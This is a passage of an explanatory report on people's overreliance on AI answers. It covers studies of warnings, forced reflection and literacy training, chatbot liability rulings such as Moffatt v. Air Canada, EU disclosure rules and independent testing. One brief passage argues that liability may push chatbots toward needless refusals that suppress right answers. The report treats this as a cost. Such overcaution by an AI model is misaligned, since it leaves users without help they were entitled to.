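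A second experiment, with 620 people, added a correction after the article. It told readers that fact-checking had found some of the arguments misleading, and it summarised criticisms of the theory. The correction significantly reduced agreement, while the advance warning alone again did not. However, the estimated reductions were 0.36 standard deviations for the correction and 0.25 for the warning, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Together, the warning and the correction brought agreement close to that of people who had never read the misleading claims.

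Corrections have an obvious drawback for chatbot users, which is that someone must already know the answer is wrong.

### Telling people where a system fails

A more useful warning would tell people which answers to doubt. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested such warnings with 225 people, who each classified 30 hotel reviews, satellite images or photographs of birds. Some had no AI, some had a simulated one, and others had the same AI with a note whenever an item belonged to a type on which it did badly, such as two similar species of woodpecker. The AI was right on 95% of ordinary items but only 40% and 20% of the two difficult types.

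People who saw the notes were about 14 percentage points more accurate on reviews and 8 points more accurate on birds than people without AI. They were not significantly more accurate on satellite images, which people already classified about 90% correctly without AI. The notes did not significantly improve overall accuracy in any task compared with the same AI without notes, but with only 25 people per group, the study could easily have missed a real improvement.

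The notes clearly helped people correct the AI only on the woodpeckers. People who saw the AI's answers without notes did worse on these birds than people with no AI, and adding the notes eliminated that drop. On the reviews, most of the gain over people without AI came from items that had no note, where accepting the AI's answers was sensible because 95% of them were right.

But the notes made no significant difference on the type of review that the AI got right only about 20% of the time, possibly because, as Cabrera and colleagues suggest, they didn't make clear what people should do. Since a review is either genuine or fake, someone who knew the AI's accuracy on these reviews could get about 80% of them right by always choosing the opposite of its answer. Blanchard and colleagues say in their review that the notes improved appropriate reliance across three domains, which overstates these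 results.

An airline could add such a note to answers about fees if it found in tests that the chatbot often got them wrong. Cabrera and colleagues point out that fixing a fault in the model itself can be expensive and can cause other faults. The airline would need to update the notes whenever it changed the model, or people would check the wrong answers.

### Making people think first

Everyone in the experiment by Bo and colleagues had to answer before seeing any advice, which may itself have made them think harder. Researchers call a design that interrupts quick acceptance a cognitive forcing function. Doctors and pilots use similar methods, such as checklists.

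In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested cognitive forcing with 199 people, who looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI that was right 75% of the time suggested replacements and gave reasons. Some people saw its suggestions immediately, while others first had to give their own answer, wait 30 seconds or click a button.

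When the AI overlooked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, people who saw its suggestion immediately followed it 64% of the time and picked the right ingredient 8% of the time. People given a design meant to force reflection followed it 48% of the time and picked the right ingredient 27% of the time. People without AI picked the right ingredient 49% of the time, so the forcing design undid less than half of the harm to accuracy.

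Over all the meals, forcing made almost no difference to how often people picked the right ingredient (57% with it and 56% without). The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, so these averages imply that accuracy on the other three quarters was about 67% with forcing and 72% without. If a share *r* of the AI's suggestions are right, then, in percentage points,

change in accuracy from forcing = (1 − *r*) × 19 − *r* × 5

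Forced reflection raises accuracy only when the AI is right less than about 79% of the time. With an AI that was right 91% of the time, it would lower accuracy by about 3 points. This estimate is rough because the 5-point loss in cases where the AI is right could easily be due to chance. Forced reflection could still be worthwhile where following a wrong suggestion does far more harm than ignoring a right one.

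Forced reflection also takes time: a 30-second wait per question adds five minutes a day for someone who asks ten questions. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex, and those who enjoy thinking hard liked and trusted these designs less than immediate suggestions.

Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forced reflection mostly benefited people who enjoy thinking hard, but the evidence is mixed. When the AI was wrong, the share who picked the right ingredient rose from 8% to 29% among these people and from 9% to 26% among the other participants. A larger difference between the groups appeared only when participants also had to choose the best replacement.

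Newer assistants write whole drafts, which give people more to check than a single suggestion does. In Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues' *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), 214 people used an AI that showed both its plan for a writing task and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, some participants had to identify the plan's assumptions, some had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, and some had to do both. Asking about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without increasing mental effort, but participants found the questions about changing a step more helpful.

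Other attempts to reduce overreliance have had mixed results. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites evidence that questions prompting people to reason about a language model's answer can help them spot flawed claims. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment with 373 participants in which three designs meant to force reflection failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. This may be because forcing people to stop doesn't make an answer easier to check. *AI Watchdog* also cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI took less effort than solving the problem alone.

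### Training in AI literacy

AI literacy training should help people tell true from false, not just make them doubt more. *Echoes of Doubt* (Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues, 2025) tested both effects with 897 Canadian adults. Some watched a two-minute video on how people can use ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney to make fake political news. Others watched a video about making art with these tools, or no video. All then judged whether the events in eight news items had happened. Four items were genuine and four were AI-generated fakes.

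The researchers measured discrimination with an index called *d*′:

*d*′ = *z*(share of genuine items judged genuine) − *z*(share of fake items judged genuine)

Here *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve, and a *d*′ of 0 means a person can't tell genuine news from fake. The average *d*′ was 0.12 without a video and 0.14 after the video about fake news. On the discrimination scale used earlier, where 0.5 is chance, these are about 0.53 and 0.54. But the odds of calling an item fake were 16% higher after that video, with no sign that the increase was limited to fake items.

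That is a small change, roughly four more "fake" verdicts per 100 items, and a separate test of bias showed no significant difference between the groups. The video gave no tips on spotting fakes, so it was closer to a warning than to training.

Practical training seems to work better, at least for pictures. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) reports that training helped analysts tell real images from AI-generated ones, but also that such training often makes people more sceptical of real images. The benefits may also fade. The paper describes an evaluation in which Facebook's tips for spotting false news improved Americans' ability to tell true news from false by 26.5%, but not permanently.

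Trials of training for chatbot users have had mixed results. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) found that training improved how students managed their use of a language model in a science task. It also cites a 2025 paper, co-authored by Aru, which found that short-term training did not reduce overreliance on wrong recommendations from ChatGPT. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who did a role-playing exercise about how language models learn scored higher on AI literacy than a control group, but not significantly higher on the questions about AI persuasion.

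Even long courses don't fully protect people from overreliance on AI. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy programme. They worked through six fictitious cases with optional help from ChatGPT, which about 70% of them used. Those whose ChatGPT suggestions contained planted errors scored significantly lower than those whose suggestions had none. But every physician had taken the course, so the trial didn't test whether it reduced the harm. There was also no group without AI, so some of the gap may be due to good advice raising the other group's scores.

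### Reliance without doubt or checking

Most of these experiments recorded people's final answers but not how they reached them. In the experiment by Bo and colleagues, for example, people who saw red words may have reread them and found a flaw in the argument, or the colour may have put them off the advice. All 18 studies listed in the review by Blanchard and colleagues examined reliance, while six examined verification and only two examined skepticism.

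None of the 18 studies compared different kinds of content within one experiment. So they can't show whether people are more careful with an answer about a drug dose than with one about a film, or whether a warning about risky topics would lead them to be.

Blanchard and colleagues recommend measuring skepticism, attempted checks and successful checks separately. Logs of people's behaviour can help. In one study they reviewed, Liu and colleagues planted plausible misinformation in a language model's responses and recorded how 77 people used them for quizzes, summaries and travel plans. People who relied on the model too much often pasted in whole paragraphs without first trying to understand the task. Some also hesitated over the misinformation and then accepted it, so a warning that only made them hesitate would not have been enough.

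## What can liability, disclosure rules and independent testing do?

Warnings, links and training all leave the checking to readers, and the organisation that issues an answer can usually check it far more cheaply than they can. For the airline passenger, checking the rule on flight changes wasn't worth the time it took. If 1,000 passengers ask the same question and reason the same way, nobody checks. With a 10% chance of a wrong answer, about 100 of them lose $75 each. The airline wrote the fare rules, so it could have an employee spend a day testing the chatbot's answers about them for, say, $500. If the employee finds errors 80% of the time,

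benefit of the airline's check = 1,000 × 0.10 × 0.80 × $75 = $6,000

The check pays for itself once 84 passengers ask.

A real check might cost more than $500, because a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time and the airline would have to retest it whenever the model changed. Users also know some things that the issuer doesn't, such as their own symptoms. But the bigger obstacle is that the passengers bear the whole $6,000 loss, so the airline has little reason to spend the $500. Liability gives it a reason by making it pay for the loss, while disclosure rules and published tests work mainly by affecting its reputation.

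### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's mistake involves Air Canada. When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that people could apply for the reduced fare after travelling, within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page on the same website that ruled this out. Moffatt flew at full price and applied within the 90 days, but didn't get the refund. An Air Canada employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed to the link.

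Moffatt took Air Canada to a small-claims body in British Columbia for negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed them a duty of care, that it had carelessly made a wrong or misleading statement, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result.

In the Civil Resolution Tribunal case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

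Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the right rule elsewhere on the site. Rivers replied that customers had no way of knowing that one part of the site was accurate and another wasn't, and that the airline hadn't explained why they should have to check one against the other. The airline had to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, with 650.88 for damages and the rest for interest and fees.

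Moffatt's reliance was legally reasonable, although opening one link might have revealed the error. The decision determines who should pay for a mistake, but it doesn't make the next chatbot answer more likely to be true.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024 BCCRT 149) is a weak precedent. Hedley (2024), in a message to a mailing list on the law of obligations, called it "a low-level decision" that analysed the problem rather superficially. Air Canada supplied neither the contract terms it relied on nor any information about how the chatbot worked. The chatbot's error may not have been an AI hallucination, although people often describe it as one. Moffatt used the chatbot weeks before ChatGPT's release, and an employee may have given the chatbot the wrong rule.

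### Later rulings in Germany and the United States

Few people would spend 15 months pursuing an airline over $75. If one in 100 of the misled passengers in the example made a claim, the airline would pay $75 in total, much less than the $500 check. Individual claims therefore give companies little reason to prevent losses that are small for each customer, even when they are large in total.

One way round this is to let a consumer group sue. In May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, in Germany, ruled against a cosmetic treatment company whose chatbot had described its two directors, both doctors, as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. They had no such qualification. Because the claimant was a consumer association, no patient had to prove a loss (CMS, *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH*, 2026). The court banned the company from repeating the claims,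 with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation.

The company argued that consumers know chatbots make mistakes and would check. The court disagreed, saying that many consumers place particular trust in a computer's answer because they think machines make fewer mistakes than people. This belief is called the machine heuristic, and the experiments on it are less clear than the court suggests. The court had better evidence that the company could control the chatbot's answers. After the complaint, the company stopped the error by adding an instruction to the chatbot and a filter for the German word for "specialist", which it could have done before launch.

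DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) takes the Hamm and Air Canada cases as signs that judges will treat a chatbot's statements like any other content on a company's website. The Hamm ruling isn't final, because the court allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

Later in May, a Munich court applied similar reasoning to Google's AI Overviews, which had linked a publishing house to subscription scams. Google argued that users could check the summary against its links and knew not to trust AI blindly. LG München I (2026) held that whoever makes a statement is normally liable for it even if others can check it. It added that the summaries would be much less useful if people had to open every link. The court considered Google able to compare a summary with its source pages, and said Google hadn't done so even after the publisher complained. The court issued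 an interim injunction, and ASIS International reports that Google plans to appeal.

Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, sees these two rulings and earlier ones from Frankfurt and Hamburg as converging on the view that companies are responsible for what their AI systems produce. But on 1 June 2026 a Berlin court held that users understand AI search summaries as drawn from other websites, and declined to treat them as the search company's own commercial statements, according to Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a law firm's commentary. The Munich and Berlin rulings could both stand, since the Munich case concerned a company's reputation and the Berlin case concerned trademarks and unfair competition.

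Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that an American court refused in July to dismiss activist Robby Starbuck's suit against Google over false AI statements. The ruling lets the suit continue but doesn't decide who should win.

American regulators have also acted against companies that exaggerate what their AI can do. Blanchard and colleagues describe a Federal Trade Commission campaign that began in 2024 and a $193,000 penalty for DoNotPay, which had marketed its chatbot as equivalent to a human lawyer. They argue that such marketing can undo the doubt a company's disclaimer is meant to raise.

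### Does liability make answers more accurate?

The cases show that companies can correct particular errors when someone complains. The cosmetic company changed its chatbot, Air Canada said it had noted the issue so it could update its own, and Google's later summaries warned readers not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company of a similar name. But these responses all came before the rulings, and correcting one answer doesn't show that a company has tested the others. The rulings also didn't measure whether chatbots became more accurate. Court sanctions for invented citations aren't encouraging either, since they probably don't explain the recent fall in such cases.

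The main objection is that liability could make AI systems less useful. Grünecker warns that treating every generated answer as the provider's own statement could encourage overly restrictive moderation. A company that pays for wrong answers and earns little from right ones may prefer its chatbot to say "please call us", which would send the passenger back to the phone queue. Yona and colleagues showed in their simulation how many right answers such caution can suppress.

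This objection is much weaker when the company can easily look up the truth, as an airline can with its own fares or a clinic with its own doctors' qualifications. It is stronger for a general chatbot that answers questions about medieval history, because the developer has no list of right answers. Liability does little about such errors anyway, since someone who repeats a wrong date in conversation hasn't suffered a loss that a court would compensate.

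### What Article 50 requires

Disclosure rules require companies to say when AI is involved, so that people can decide how far to trust the result. The most important is Article 50 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act. It requires providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Providers of systems that generate text, pictures, sound or video must mark the output in a way that software can detect. Organisations that publish AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it, unless the text has gone through human review or editorial control and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

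The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for Article 50. An amendment in force since 27 July postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to National Law Review, but those duties are separate from Article 50. Providers whose systems were already on the market got a few extra months to add the software-readable marks. Grünecker notes that the EU has also published a non-binding code of practice on AI-generated content.

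Disclosure does little for the airline passenger, who already knows that the chatbot is a chatbot. A label that is the same on every answer, like a general warning, can't show which answers to doubt. Labels are more informative on news articles, which readers would otherwise assume a journalist wrote.

### The cost of being honest

News organisations may lose trust by labelling AI-assisted articles. In *Or they could just not use it?*, Toff and Simon showed 1,483 Americans one of three AI-generated articles, about the film *Barbie*, a BRICS summit or the investigation of Hunter Biden. All carried the name of an invented outlet, "Intelligent Press". Some participants saw a label saying the outlet had used AI, some saw a list of the news reports behind the article, and others saw both or neither.

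The label lowered trust in the outlet from 5.9 to 5.5 out of 10, a small effect of about 0.17 standard deviations. The effect was largest among people who already trusted the news most, and it appeared only among those who knew more about how journalists work.

The label hardly changed ratings of the article's accuracy (2.06 without it and 2.03 with it) or fairness. Readers thought less of the outlet but did not become more doubtful of what it had told them, so the label failed if its purpose was to make people more careful with AI-written claims.

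It is harder to say whether readers were wrong to lose trust, because nobody measured how accurate "Intelligent Press" was. Either the 5.9 it received without the label or the 5.5 it received with the label could be the better-calibrated rating. Every article in the experiment was AI-generated, so people who saw no label may have trusted the outlet because they assumed it employed reporters, an assumption the label corrected. An outlet that hides its use of AI keeps the extra trust, so outlets have an incentive not to disclose it. More than 80% of participants, however, said that news organisations should tell readers when they use AI.

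Trusting News' *How AI disclosures in news help — and also hurt — trust with audiences* reports on a project with ten newsrooms in the United States, Brazil and Switzerland. The newsrooms added AI disclosures to real stories and invited readers to take a survey. Of those who responded, 42% said the disclosure made them less likely to trust the story, and 30% said it made them more likely to. These figures probably overstate how strongly ordinary readers react, since people with strong feelings about AI are more likely to fill in a survey about it. Three in ten respondents thought that news organisations should never use AI.

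Trusting News, a group that helps newsrooms build trust, also ran two experiments with more representative samples of Americans. Labels saying that journalists had used AI to transcribe interviews or analyse documents slightly lowered trust in the organisation. Labels about AI-written first drafts and summaries also lowered it, but by amounts that could be due to chance, and labels about translation made almost no difference. Readers are unlikely to mind AI transcription more than AI drafting, so the differences between these uses may be mostly noise.

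### Do sources or human review soften the penalty?

In Toff and Simon's experiment, the label lowered trust mainly when the article had no list of sources. A newsroom could therefore avoid most of the loss of trust by adding a list. This is a good solution if the sources support the article. But in Li and Aral's experiment, invented links raised trust as much as valid ones, so a list might reassure readers just as much when its sources don't support the article.

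Mentioning human review in an AI label helps only partly. In the first Trusting News experiment, confidence in the news organisation rose as labels gave more detail about how and why journalists had used AI and said that a person had reviewed the result. But confidence was highest when there was no label or the label said that no AI had been used. Trusting News concludes that people react more strongly to learning that AI was used than to any reassurance that follows.

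The design of a label also affects how many people see it. In the second experiment, more than 80% of people noticed labels at the bottom or side of the page, but only 44% noticed labels that appeared when they hovered over an icon. For translated articles, only 26% noticed the hover labels. Trusting News suggests that a label people have to click on may be a good compromise, because it offers disclosure without attracting unwanted attention. That seems like the wrong way to inform readers, since it protects trust by making the information easy to miss. It could also be a legal risk in Europe, because Article 50 requires disclosures to be clear and distinguishable.

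### Publishing error rates by topic

A label shows that AI was involved, while a test can show how often it is wrong. Suppose a chatbot answers 1,000 questions and gets 91% right. Of these questions, 800 concern stable facts, and it gets 24 of them wrong. The other 200 concern rules that changed recently, and it gets 66 of those wrong. A user has time to check 200 answers and catches 80% of the errors in them:

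errors caught by checking at random = 200 × 0.09 × 0.80 ≈ 14

errors caught by checking the recent rules = 66 × 0.80 ≈ 53

The published error rates let the user catch nearly four times as many errors with the same effort. Users can't easily work out these rates themselves, but an independent tester can do it once for everybody.

The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), which the EBU and BBC published alongside their study of AI assistants' answers about news, shows what such a test could measure. It defines a good answer as one that is accurate, gives enough context, separates opinion from fact and has clear sources. It also describes 38 ways assistants can fail to meet these criteria, 14 of which concern sourcing.

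The detail is useful because different errors need different remedies. Copilot, for example, wrote that NATO had 30 members and that Sweden hadn't joined, correctly citing a Canadian news story from 2023 that was out of date. A reader who opened the link could have become surer of the wrong answer, so better citations wouldn't help, but prioritizing recent pages in search might. Newer sources wouldn't fix an error by Perplexity, which found nothing about an alleged Nazi salute by Elon Musk on a Georgian broadcaster's website and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, Musk hadn't made one.

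The toolkit could also make liability more predictable. Courts ask whether a company took reasonable care, and a company that had tested its chatbot against a public standard could offer that testing as evidence.

But a list of possible errors isn't a set of error rates. For an error rate of about 20%, a tester needs roughly 246 answers to get within 5 percentage points:

answers needed = 1.96² × 0.20 × 0.80 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 246

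Testing four assistants on ten topics would take about 9,800 answers, over three times the 2,709 behind the broadcasters' headline results. It would take even more if questions were repeated, because repeated answers to one question tend to share the same mistake.

The tester would also have to keep testing, since companies replace their models every few months. The EBU has called continuing independent monitoring essential for this reason, but its 2025 figures were still in use the following July. Monitoring is slow partly because journalists have to read the answers. A language model could grade them more cheaply, but it would make errors of its own.

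Companies may train their models to do well on published test questions, which would make the scores improve faster than the answers people get. Testers can reduce this by keeping some questions secret and replacing them often, although outsiders can't inspect the secret ones. A tester that, unlike the broadcasters, doesn't compete with the assistants would also be more convincing.

Whether people would use the test results is uncertain. In the closest evidence, an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, notes about an AI's weak spots had mixed effects even though they appeared beside the relevant items. A table of error rates on a website that few people visit would probably have less effect. Published rates might still help people who never see them, if companies compete to improve their scores or institutions use the rates to choose which system to buy.

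### Human review before publication

An institution can also have a person check AI text before anyone else sees it. This is practical for a news article or a government leaflet, which one person can review and thousands can read, but not for a chatbot that writes a new answer to every question. Staff can instead review the documents the chatbot draws on, or write fixed answers to the questions where mistakes do the most harm.

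Review works only if the reviewer finds the errors, and reviewers can overrely on AI as Shaw and Nave's participants did. A professional editor with the sources at hand should do better than someone solving puzzles for a small fee. But an editor who approves dozens of good drafts in a row has little reason to expect the next one to be bad, and a deadline makes it tempting to skim.

Weak review can leave readers worse off if it persuades them to stop checking. Suppose 9% of a system's answers are wrong and readers check half of them, catching every error they check:

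wrong answers acted on, without review = 9% × 0.50 = 4.5%

Now suppose a reviewer catches only 20% of the errors, and readers who see "reviewed by a human" no longer check at all:

wrong answers acted on, with review = 9% × 0.80 = 7.2%

Under these assumptions, review helps only if the reviewer catches a larger share of the errors than readers would have caught themselves. A good reviewer easily could, since many readers check nothing. But the Article 50 exemption for published text requires only that a review took place, with no minimum for how many errors it must catch, so an organisation could drop the label after a careless review.

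People also overlook mistakes that have nothing to do with AI. The Air Canada decision contains two addition errors of $10 each, both against Moffatt, who should have received $670.88 in damages instead of $650.88. Reviewers of AI text therefore don't need to be perfect to be useful, but their employers should know how good they are. Employers could plant known errors in some of the drafts and measure what share the reviewers catch, as airports do when they show baggage screeners images of fake weapons. Publishing that share would be much more informative than a note that a human had looked at the text.
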